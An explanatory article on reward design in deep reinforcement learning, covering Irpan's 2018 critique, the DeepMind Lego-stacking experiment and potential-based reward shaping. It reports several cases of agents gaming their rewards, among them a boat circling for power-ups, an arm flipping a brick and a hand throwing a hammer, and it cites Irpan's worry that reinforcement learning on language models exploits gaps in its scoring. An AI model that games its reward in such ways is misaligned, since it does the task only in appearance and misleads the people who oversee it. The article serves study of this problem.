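# Dense and Sparse Rewards in Deep Reinforcement Learning: Why One Gets Hacked and the Other Stalls

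## Irpan's argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (the joint angles of a robot, say, or the pixels of a video game), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor gamma for each step of delay, so that the return from step t onwards is

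G(t) = R(t+1) + gamma · R(t+2) + gamma² · R(t+3) + …

The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest possible average return. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents either the policy or estimates of future return from which the agent derives its policy, and training adjusts the network's weights.

The agent has no labelled examples of correct actions, so it has to try actions whose value it does not yet know (exploration) and repeat those that have already earned reward (exploitation). All its data come from its own current policy, so an agent that never reaches a good state learns nothing about that state.

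A person usually designs the reward function, and Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, argued that this person must choose between bad options. Alex Irpan worked on robotics at Google Brain, and his essay, published that February, lists a practitioner's complaints about a field he wanted to see succeed.

### Dense, shaped and sparse

One of Irpan's recurring examples is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards in a vertical plane. Its reward is its velocity, which is dense because the robot receives it at every step and it is informative from the first movement. A reward of 1 for crossing a finish line, and 0 at every other moment, would be sparse.

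"Dense" and "sparse" describe how often reward arrives, while "shaped" means that the designer has added rewards to guide the agent toward the goal. A velocity bonus is shaping if the designer wants a robot to cross a finish line, but if the designer only wants the robot to run fast, rewarding speed is just a dense reward. A shaped reward can also be fairly sparse, such as one given at a finish line and two checkpoints. Irpan uses "shaped" more loosely, for any reward that rises as the agent nears the goal, and he counts HalfCheetah's velocity reward as shaped. The narrower sense is useful because an agent can earn the added reward without getting closer to the goal. Irpan sees no such problem in Atari games, where the goal is the score itself.

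### The argument

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The reward function must capture exactly what the designer wants, because training tends to overfit to whatever the function actually pays for.
2. Shaped rewards are often much easier to learn from, since they give positive feedback before the agent can solve the whole task. They can also bias learning towards behaviour that nobody wanted.
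3. A sparse reward for the finished task avoids that bias. Sometimes the agent can learn from it. Often it cannot, because it meets too little positive reward to learn anything.
4. The designer is therefore left adding terms and adjusting coefficients until the right behaviour comes out.

Irpan illustrates his argument with a robot arm that tipped a Lego brick over instead of lifting it. He found that tuning the reward was sometimes necessary but never taught him anything. "Dilemma" is a convenient label for the argument, but Irpan does not use the word, and it is a little too strong because he qualifies his premises with "often" and "sometimes". He was describing how deep reinforcement learning behaved in practice in 2018, and he says he is not confident that the criticisms apply to smaller problems that need no deep network.

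A sparse reward avoids the bias only to the extent that its test of success is sound, as one of Irpan's own examples shows. Researchers at Salesforce trained a text summariser on ROUGE, an automatic metric that compares a summary with reference summaries. Their reinforcement learning model got the highest ROUGE score but wrote broken fragments, and they ended up using a different model. Rewards for partial progress did not cause this failure, because ROUGE is computed on a finished summary. The final test was a poor measure of summary quality.

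### Why a sparse reward stalls

Suppose an untrained policy, acting more or less at random, completes the task with probability p in each episode. The first success then takes 1/p episodes on average, but for small p there is about a 37% chance of seeing no success in the first 1/p episodes.

During that wait the agent does not improve slowly. It does not improve at all. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights directly so as to raise the expected return, estimate the direction of improvement from a batch of M episodes:

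gradient ≈ (1/M) · Σ over episodes and steps of [∇ log π(action | state) × G]

Here π is the policy's probability of the action taken, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. G is the return that followed. If every return in the batch is zero, every term is zero and the update leaves the policy where it was, with the same p as before. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-Reward*, describe the same thing as a landscape: to a learner that has received only zeros, the expected return is flat, and a flat function has no uphill direction. The usual exploration tricks, such as taking a random action now and then, do not help, because on flat ground they too amount to choosing evenly among the actions. (Strictly, the true expected return is not flat. With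 a reward of 1 for success and no discounting it equals p, which varies a little from policy to policy. A batch of failures just contains no trace of the slope.)

How small p gets depends on how many things must go right in a row. If the first reward requires a precise sequence of N actions, each with a fixed probability, the expected wait grows exponentially in N, a point made in OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018). Take a task with four possible actions at each step, of which one is right, and let any wrong action end the episode. A random policy succeeds with probability (1/4)^N. At one episode per second:

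| Correct steps required | Average episodes to first reward | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 15 | about 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

With dense rewards, the agent instead receives a reward for each correct step. An idealised learner that repeats every rewarded action and guesses only at the first unsolved step fails three times per step on average, so it gets through all twenty steps in about 60 episodes. Real learners are much slower, but the gap between 60 and a trillion is why designers use dense rewards despite the risks.

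Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, is the standard real example. To get the first key, a player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, descend another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. OpenAI writes the chance of reaching the key as the product of the probabilities of completing each of these five steps. Catacora Ocana and colleagues recount that DQN, the 2015 system that reached human-level scores on many Atari games, never scored above zero on this one during training.

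They also define a sparse-reward environment by the probability that a uniformly random policy meets any reward, rather than by how few states carry one. Under that definition, distance is the most common cause of sparsity, but a nearby reward that exists for only a few steps also causes it. The definition is useful because it attributes the difficulty to a low p, which depends on the starting policy as well as the reward. Even a random policy can easily reach a finish line two steps away, and a policy pretrained on human examples may start with a workable p in an environment where a random policy's p is too low.

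### Hacking and getting stuck

Dense rewards go wrong in two ways that look alike on video. Irpan's example of reward hacking is a boat racing game from an OpenAI blog post. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the reward gave points for hitting checkpoints and for collecting power-ups that help a boat finish faster. Collecting power-ups over and over earned more points than finishing, so the better policy under that reward was to never finish. A stronger learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner, so the designers have to fix the reward.

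Irpan's HalfCheetah example, by contrast, shows a failure of exploration. In one training run the robot ended up moving forward on its back. Irpan guesses that it got there in stages. Random exploration found that falling forward beat standing still. Once the robot was falling forward consistently, it found that one large burst of force produced a backflip and a bit more reward. Once it was backflipping consistently, learning to wriggle along upside down was easier than learning to get up and run. Each stage improved on the one before and made the next more likely. Velocity was still a good reward, and running upright would have earned much more of it, but the robot was in a local optimum, where no small change to its policy helped.

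The two differ in which behaviour earns the higher return under the reward as written. The agent has hacked the reward if the unwanted behaviour earns more, and it is stuck if the wanted behaviour earns more but training never reached it.

Irpan thought that hacking was the exception and that poor local optima were much more common. He gives no count, so this is a working researcher's impression, but it implies that a dense reward can fail even when nothing is misspecified. In the one case he reports with numbers, he trained an agent to balance a simulated pendulum, a tiny problem with a reward that rises smoothly as the pendulum nears the vertical. Three of ten runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

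Irpan also passes on stories from other researchers. These are weaker evidence, since he labels them secondhand and had seen no video of any of them. In the best known, a simulated robot hand was rewarded for driving a nail into a hole, and it punched the nail in with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. In another, an agent being trained to navigate a room learned to walk out of bounds, because this ended the episode with zero reward, while staying inside mostly earned negative reward. Irpan classes this as a case of badly defined rewards, but it could equally be a local optimum, if crossing the room would have earned more than zero and the agent had not discovered this.

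### When it works, and what might help

The essay is less pessimistic than its title. Irpan reviewed the successes of the time and identified several properties that make learning easier, though none is strictly required. It helps to have nearly unlimited experience, as in a simulator, to simplify the problem first, and to let the agent play against itself. The property most relevant to his argument is a clean way to define a reward that is both learnable and ungameable, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

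That last reward arrives only when the game ends, so by the arithmetic above, learning would stall without self-play. An agent that plays a copy of itself wins about half of the decisive games from the beginning, so p starts near one half however badly both sides play.

Neural architecture search, in which a learning system designs other neural networks, used another good kind of reward. It rewarded the system for the finished network's accuracy on held-out data, which was what the researchers cared about. Even a small improvement in accuracy, such as from 70% to 71%, increases this reward. Irpan thinks this helps explain why the system needed only about 12,800 trained networks, while other problems took millions of examples.

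If the reward has to be shaped, Irpan wants it at least to be rich, with frequent signals that come soon after the actions that caused them. For example, bots for the video games Dota 2 and Super Smash Bros. Melee could earn reward for each hit that landed. He still warns that any shaping risks teaching the agent the wrong objective. This warning is too strong as a general rule, because potential-based shaping, which the essay does not discuss, provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

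Several of Irpan's proposals address the shortage of signal. Hindsight experience replay creates positive rewards from failed attempts, and other techniques give the agent extra tasks to learn alongside the main one. Another proposal is to learn the reward function from demonstrations or human ratings instead of having a designer write it. Irpan was struck that in one 2017 experiment a reward learned from ratings was better shaped for learning than the original hand-written one. He also suggested using supervised learning to produce a reasonable policy and then fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning, as the first version of the Go program AlphaGo had done. He doubted that faster hardware would fix everything.

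### Replies and later remarks

About two years later, Tessler, at the Technion in Israel, replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of Irpan's complaints. Tessler's examples include methods that need less data, methods that learn from preferences where no reward function exists, and methods better suited to escaping bad local optima. Tessler says deep reinforcement learning "works" once it finds good solutions consistently instead of succeeding on some random seeds and failing on others. That answers the pendulum complaint fairly directly, and the HalfCheetah complaint in part. It does much less for the choice between a reward that an agent can game and one that it never reaches. Preference learning bears on the problem of gaming, but none of the advances Tessler lists is aimed at rewards the agent never reaches.

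Irpan has written about the subject several times since, without revisiting the essay. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan (2019) discussed DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II and observed that big reinforcement learning projects tend either not to work at all or to become very good with enough computing power. He thought everything fails early on because the learning signal is so weak. AlphaStar's first win over a professional took almost three years of research, and the second took seven more days of training. He was also surprised by how far imitating human games had carried the agent before reinforcement learning began. These observations fit the stall, where the hard part is getting p up from near zero.

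Irpan (2024) called deep reinforcement learning from scratch "insane", though useful as a benchmark, and said he had always expected the field to eventually apply reinforcement learning to models already trained by other means. Developers have since trained language models this way. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning against automatically checkable rewards as a major new stage of their training in 2025.

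Irpan was still concerned about reward hacking in December 2024, by which time he was working on an AI safety team. In *Late o1 Thoughts*, Irpan (2024) wrote that reinforcement learning and search are "uniquely awful" for their tendency to learn unintended goals or exploit gaps in the function that scores them. He credited much of the good behaviour of earlier language models to a penalty that kept them close to a supervised baseline, and worried that heavier reinforcement learning would undo this.

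Irpan came closest to revising his 2018 verdict in 2020, when he remarked that deep reinforcement learning had improved a little faster than he expected. He quoted the remark again in the January 2024 post. He did not revisit the essay when he marked the blog's tenth anniversary in August 2025, or a year later in *Eleven Years* (Irpan, 2026). He did write there that model misbehaviour "does not feel handled".

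## The Lego-stacking experiment

Irpan's Lego example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), by Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind. Their main question was whether an agent could learn to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another with little enough practice for a real robot, and they found in simulation that it could. As part of this work, they trained agents on the same task with either a sparse reward or one of three shaped rewards, so the paper directly compares the two options in Irpan's argument.

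The simulated arm was modeled on the Jaco, a commercial robot arm, and had six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. The policy set the velocity of all nine joints every 50 milliseconds, and an episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The agent observed the joint angles and velocities, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the "pinch site", the point where the fingertips would meet. Both the agent and the reward function could use exact positions, so the agent didn't have to find the bricks in camera images. The team trained ten agents per condition, each with different random initial weights.

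The learning algorithm was a distributed version of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two networks. The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates more highly. DDPG also stores past steps in memory and trains on random samples of them, so an agent can learn from one lucky success many times. If every stored reward is zero, though, the critic learns to predict zero for every action, which gives the actor no direction for improvement, and learning stalls much as it does with a policy gradient.

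Popov and colleagues made two changes to DDPG. They had sixteen simulated robots gather experience in parallel, and they updated the networks up to 40 times per step of experience instead of once.

### Four rewards for one task

The team first trained the two halves of the task separately, with a sparse reward for each. In one half, the agent had to lift a brick 3 cm off the table. In the other, it started with the brick in its gripper and had to stack it. The sparse reward worked for both because random movement reached each goal often enough for the agent to learn.

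The algorithm also mattered. After a million steps, the original DDPG had made no visible progress on stacking, and only a few of its agents had learned to grasp. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps for stacking and 300,000 for grasping. Popov and colleagues suspected that the original version learned too little from the data it already had. A sparse reward can therefore fail even when the agent sometimes earns it.

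For the full task both bricks started on the table, and the results depended heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Paid at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 if stacked | No learning |
| Grasp | As above, or 0.25 if brick 1 is lifted | Learns to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | As above, or 0.125 if the hand is at brick 1 | Learns to grasp much sooner, but gets no further |
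| Full composite | As above, plus smooth distance terms | Solves the full task |

The appendix gives the full composite reward as a formula with four cases, of which the agent receives the first that applies:

- 1, if brick 1 is stacked on brick 2
- 0.25 + 0.25 · r₂, if brick 1 is more than a threshold height above the table
- 0.125, if the pinch site is inside a small box around brick 1
- 0.125 · r₁, otherwise

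The two distance terms are

r₁ = 1 − tanh²(w₁ · distance from the pinch site to brick 1)

r₂ = 1 − tanh²(w₂ · distance from brick 1 to its place on top of brick 2)

Each term is 1 when the distance is zero and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by the constants w₁ and w₂. (In the printed formula, r₂ takes the hand's position instead of the target's. This must be a misprint, because the definition of r₂ and the description of the reward both use the target.)

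With this reward the agents learned the whole task from scratch in under 10 million steps, which would take 16 real robots less than ten hours.

In the two intermediate conditions, agents still stalled, but at a later stage. Once an agent held the brick, its reward stayed at 0.25 wherever it carried the brick, until the bricks were stacked. The r₂ term provided guidance at this stage by increasing the reward as the brick approached its target. The agents' difficulty without r₂ is a bit surprising, since agents that started with the brick in hand had learned to stack from a reward for success alone. One possible reason is that those agents lost no reward by experimenting, while an agent with a grasp reward lost 0.25 per step whenever it dropped the brick.

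### Three failures on the way

Popov and colleagues warned that shaping usually changes the solution to the problem and that a small mistake can make learning fail completely. They listed three failures from their own attempts to design the reward.

In one case, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. The reward for lifting the brick didn't depend on how the fingers held it, but success at the next stage did.

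In another, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. The paper does not specify where this gap occurred. The published test for a stack checks only the brick's position, not whether the gripper has opened. The reward could therefore have dropped when the agent released the brick, or slightly earlier if the brick sank below the grasp height as the agent lowered it.

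In the third failure, the agent flipped the brick, and accounts of the cause differ. Popov and colleagues say only that the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". Irpan says the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by tipping the brick over. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post about agents that satisfy an objective literally but not as intended, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) also name the bottom face, and add that the reward applied when the agent was not touching the brick. Neither Irpan nor the original paper mentions this condition, which would be odd for a grasping reward.

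Both Irpan and the post suggest that more height earned more reward. On DeepMind's copy of the post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, a reader asked why the arm had not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount once the bottom face was above 3 cm. This version is more convincing because it matches the form of the published grasp reward and explains why the agent only flipped the brick.

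The detail about the bottom face is plausible, but the accounts that agree on it may not be independent. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, credits Irpan for its Lego entry, so the later accounts may partly go back to him. The DeepMind researchers could also have asked their colleagues.

### What the incentives look like

Popov and colleagues did not publish the faulty draft of the reward, so nobody can recalculate exactly what the flip earned. The numbers in the published rewards can still serve as an illustration. Suppose 100 steps of the episode remain, and ignore discounting:

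| For the remaining 100 steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The hand stays far from the brick | about 0 | about 0 |
| The hand stays at the brick | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| A tipped brick passes the grasp test | 0.25 | 25 |
| The hand holds the brick near its target | up to 0.5 | up to 50 |
| The bricks stay stacked | 1 | 100 |

(Under the full composite reward, a tipped brick would earn somewhat more than 0.25 if it lay close to brick 2.)

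Tipping the brick earns as much as lifting it properly, and the arm has nothing left to do after the initial push. But tipping earns only a quarter as much as finishing the stack. If the draft reward rewarded stacking on the same scale, flipping was a local optimum created by the mistake in the grasp test, whereas circling for power-ups was the best policy under the boat race's reward. With a correct test, tipping the brick would have earned at most 0.125 per step, the same as reaching it. Irpan's best-known example of a badly specified reward may therefore also be an example of an agent getting stuck, which he thought was a much more common problem.

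The same reward values might also discourage an agent from letting go of the brick. Let q be the chance that letting go produces a stack. An agent that keeps holding the brick near its target earns up to 0.5 per step. If it lets go, it earns 1 per step with probability q and otherwise roughly nothing, assuming it cannot recover the brick. Letting go is then better only if q is above about one half. If the hand stays beside the fallen brick and collects 0.125 per step, the threshold drops to about 43%. Under the simpler grasp reward, holding the brick earns only 0.25 per step, so the threshold is one quarter. The full composite reward therefore requires a higher chance of success to make letting go worthwhile, yet it was the only one of the four rewards that worked from a tabletop start. Presumably the distance term brought the brick so close to its target that a stack became likely.

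It also mattered that the agent received the stacking reward at every step. The paper treats returns above 100 as a sign of robust stacking, which an agent could not reach with a single reward of 1. If success had given a reward of 1 once and ended the episode, the agent could have received as much by holding the brick in place for two more steps. The underlying problem is that the shaped reward keeps rewarding the agent for staying in a promising state, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it for moving into such a state and penalizes it for leaving.

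A later stacking reward addressed both the flip and the failure to let go. *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, a 2021 paper on stacking objects of diverse shapes, bases the lifting reward on the height of the object's centroid, with the reward rising between 5.5 and 10 cm. It multiplies this reward by a term that rewards closing the gripper only when the gripper is already very close to the object. Merely tipping the object over therefore brings little or no lifting reward. A final stage rewards moving the gripper away while the objects stay stacked.

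Stacking rewards that come from a learned model can also have loopholes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on scores from Robometer, a model that estimates from images whether an attempt succeeded. The task was to place a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. In one of three arrangements of the cubes, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%.

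Luo and colleagues had predicted which arrangement would go wrong. Their rule was that an outcome becomes more common in training if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace, even if full success scores higher still. The flipped brick fits this rule because it only had to score higher than what the agent was already doing, not higher than a stack.

### Starting partway through

Besides sparse rewards and more careful shaping, Popov and colleagues tested changing where the episodes began. Irpan does not mention this remedy, though he says at the start of his essay that he usually cites papers for their negative examples and leaves out the positive ones.

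In the simpler version, some episodes began with both bricks on the table and others with the first brick already in the gripper. This improved the results for all three shaped rewards, and some agents now solved the full task with only the grasp reward. Agents trained with the sparse reward still did not learn.

The other version used a controller that had already been trained. At the start of each episode, the controller ran for a random number of steps, up to the number it usually needed to finish the task. The learner then took over, so it could begin at any point in a successful attempt. With these starting points, the sparse reward was enough for every agent to learn a robust policy within 1 million steps. That is less than an hour of practice for 16 robots and about a tenth of the upper figure for learning from scratch with the full composite reward. Training episodes lasted only 50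 steps, but the tests still used the full 150.

Starting episodes along the whole path greatly reduces the number needed. In the earlier task, with four possible actions and twenty correct steps in a row, a random policy needs about a trillion episodes to succeed. If every episode instead starts at a random point on the correct path, one in twenty starts a single step from the end, where a guess succeeds one time in four. An idealised learner then needs about 80 episodes to learn the last step, about 80 more to learn the step before it, and roughly 1,600 to learn the whole task. With only two kinds of starting point, the learner still has to cross the long stretch between them.

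Somebody must supply the successful attempts, however. Popov and colleagues suggest a human demonstrator or an agent that can already solve part of the task, and they used a trained controller. They do not say which reward they had trained it with, but in their experiments only agents trained with the full composite reward solved the full task from tabletop starts alone. The result shows that a sparse reward can teach the full task once the agent starts close enough to success, but not that a designer could have skipped the shaping.

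In simulation, the trained policies were tested from 1,000 random starts and succeeded 99.2% of the time at grasping, 98.2% at stacking a brick already in hand and 95.5% at the full task. Popov and colleagues reported that early experiments on the physical robot agreed well with the simulation, but they published no success rates for those experiments.

More recent work has made the starting points easier to obtain. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra (2025) used a few expert demonstrations and a simulator that can start from any state to learn a difficult sparse-reward task with much less experience. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used no demonstrator. Their program places the object and the gripper apart, almost touching, in a firm grasp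 or close to the goal. To create the starting points close to the goal, it puts the object at the goal and knocks it loose with small random forces.

The same method then learned several long tasks, including screwing a leg into a table, without a reward designed for each one. Besides a reward for success, it used general terms for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal, so the reward was still not purely sparse. These terms were much like r₁ and r₂ in the Lego experiment, but their weights were the same for every task.

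## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In the Lego experiment, the arm could collect reward for as long as it stayed in a promising state, even if it never finished the stack. A related problem had appeared almost twenty years earlier in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In the first experiments, the agent earned a reward for approaching the goal and paid no penalty for moving off again, and it ended up circling the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

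Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the fault to a toy problem. The bicycle moves along a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each step costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal:

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
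| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for going forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Same bonus, and a charge of 3 for going back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With only the bonus, the bicycle gains 1 from every round trip and earns the most by never reaching the goal. With the charge as well, each round trip loses 2 again, as it did before the designer added anything. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives a similar example of a soccer robot that earns reward for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score.

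### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method. The designer gives every state s a number Phi(s), its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for a step from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = gamma · Phi(s′) − Phi(s)

In the toy problem, gamma is 1 and the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward gains 3 and a step back loses 3. The theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with the added term if and only if it is optimal without it. This is true for any potential function, even a badly chosen one.

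The proof is short. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. These optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over possible next states:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + gamma · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Now subtract Phi(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets both add and subtract gamma · Phi(s′):

Q*(s, a) − Phi(s) = E[ R + gamma · Phi(s′) − Phi(s) + gamma · max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Phi(s′)) ]

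The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward. The quantity Q*(s, a) − Phi(s) therefore satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, and since that equation has only one solution, it must be the optimal action value there. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Phi(s), so the best action is still the best. (Without discounting, the proof also needs every episode to end eventually, and the final state to have a potential of zero.)

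The same shift applies to the values of any policy, as Klassen notes. A policy that falls 5 points short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 5 points short under the original one. This matters because training rarely reaches the optimum.

According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2025, Porteus established a similar result before Ng and colleagues did, in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

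### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any added reward without the potential-based form makes a worse policy look optimal in at least one environment, though not necessarily in every one.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the added reward is not a difference of potentials, the agent can collect different amounts of it on two routes between the same pair of states. Someone could then build an environment where the agent must choose between those routes and the original reward slightly favours the one with less added reward. The added reward would reverse the agent's choice.

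Even given the converse, other kinds of shaping can be harmless in some environments. In the toy problem, with a bonus of 1 for going forward and no penalty for going back, each round trip still has a net reward of -1, so the bicycle does best by riding straight to the goal. Any bonus below 2 is safe there. The full composite Lego reward was not potential-based either, and the policy trained on it usually stacked the bricks.

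*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes potential-based shaping as preserving the set of optimal policies "under arbitrary transition dynamics", that is, whatever the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A designer can therefore use it without knowing those probabilities. A designer who does know them may find other shaping rewards that leave the optimal policies unchanged, but a robotics team usually doesn't know them, which is why it uses reinforcement learning.

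### Choosing a potential

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but only some help the agent learn. The ideal choice is V*(s), the best expected return available from state s. With this potential, every optimal action has a shaped value of exactly zero and every other action has a negative value, so the agent can recognise a good action from its immediate consequences. Designers don't know V* before solving the task, so they approximate it.

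Ng and colleagues tested this idea on a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal got roughly 0.8 squares closer per step. The expected number of steps to the goal was therefore about the distance divided by 0.8, and they used minus this number as the potential. At 18 squares from the goal, the potential is −22.5. They also tried half this potential, which badly underestimates the number of steps remaining.

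In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The simpler of two potentials treated the five stages as equally long, so each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to the goal. Shaping sped up learning in both tasks. However, both problems were small and had values that the designers could estimate by hand, and neither is true of most robot tasks.

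### The flipped brick with a potential

The potential-based form also removes what the Lego arm could gain by flipping the brick. Suppose the original reward is 1 for every step on which the bricks are stacked, and gamma is 1. The designer gives a potential of 0.25 to every state in which the brick passes the faulty test for "lifted", and zero to every other state. The arm receives an added reward of 0.25 when it tips the brick over, then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 on each step the brick stays tipped. When the episode ends, the potential returns to zero and the arm loses the 0.25.

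With 100 steps remaining, and counting a stacked brick as lifted, the totals are:

| What the arm does | 0.25 at every step | Potential, repaid at the end | Potential, never repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the brick alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tips it over and stops | 25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stacks it | 125 | 100 | 100.25 |

The test for "lifted" is still wrong, but flipping the brick now earns no more than doing nothing. Flipping may still attract the agent early in training, because the reward comes immediately and the deduction that cancels it may come more than a hundred steps later. The critic has to propagate that deduction back through its value estimates for the states in between. Until then, flipping the brick appears to be worth 0.25, the same as lifting it properly.

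The last column shows what happens if the programmer forgets the repayment. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general rule by summing the added terms over an episode of N steps. Every potential in the middle of the episode appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

shaped return = original return + gamma^N · Phi(last state) − Phi(first state)

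The agent can't influence the first state, but its actions affect where the episode ends, so shaping can change the best policy if the last state keeps its potential. In the Lego example, the 0.25 that is never taken back is trivial beside the reward for a stack. Grześ constructed a case where the leftover potential changes which exit the agent prefers. One exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000 · gamma and the second 100 + 10 · gamma, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever gamma is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

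The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if a time limit cuts it off, as with the 150-step episodes in the Lego experiment. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another.

### What the theorem leaves open

A potential cannot fix a bad original reward. In the boat race, endlessly collecting power-ups would still be the best policy after adding a potential based on progress around the course, because the theorem preserves the best policy even when it is unwanted.

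With a sparse reward, shaping also does not help an algorithm that only compares the returns of whole episodes. If the final potential is zero, shaping only lowers each episode's return by Phi(first state). If a robot fails twice from the same start, once after nearly finishing the task and once without moving, both episodes have a return of zero under the sparse reward, and their returns are still equal after shaping.

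The basic policy gradient has almost the same difficulty. Shaping lowers the return after each action by the potential of the state where the agent acted. This reduction is the same for every action in that state, so it can change the noise in the estimated gradient but not the gradient's average direction.

Shaping does help algorithms that learn from single steps by using their own estimates of future value. One of these is Q-learning, which in its simplest form keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One received potential-based rewards, and the other instead started with Phi(s) added to each entry in its table. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts at every update. The tables therefore always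 differ by Phi(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so the two learners behave identically under the usual rules for choosing actions.

A potential is therefore a first guess at each state's value, which experience can later correct. When the values are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends using the guess to initialize them instead of shaping the reward. Initializing a neural network this way is much harder, so shaping is still useful there.

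The equivalence also explains how a potential can harm learning without changing the optimal policy: a bad first guess at the values sends exploration to the wrong places. Wiewiora warned that if the initial values are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Because policy invariance does not determine when shaping makes learning faster, Laud and DeJong (2003) developed a separate theory of this in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*.

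Even an ideal potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose initial action values were all 1 or all −1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps, while agents that started from zero converged quickly. With this potential, the correct shaped value of an optimal action is zero. If all action values start at 1, trying an action lowers its estimate below those of the untried actions, so the agent has to work through all the others. If they start at −1, trying almost any action raises its estimate above the rest, so the agent tends to repeat whichever action it tried first.

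Müller and Kudenko showed that adding a suitable constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can compensate for the starting values. However, the last step of an episode may then carry a large reward or penalty, which can lead the agent to seek any ending or avoid all of them.

Discounting can also cause shaping to penalize progress. With a gamma of 0.99 and a current potential of 50, a step must raise the potential by more than about 0.5 to earn a positive shaping reward. A smaller increase brings a penalty. The penalties and rewards still balance over the whole episode, but a learner that relies on immediate feedback gets the wrong signal.

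### Tests with neural networks

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested the method on a simulated running robot with ten controlled leg joints. Their baseline reward covered speed, turning and general qualities such as smooth movement. They compared it with two versions that added rewards for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs, one giving them directly at each step and the other in potential-based form. They trained all three versions ten times each.

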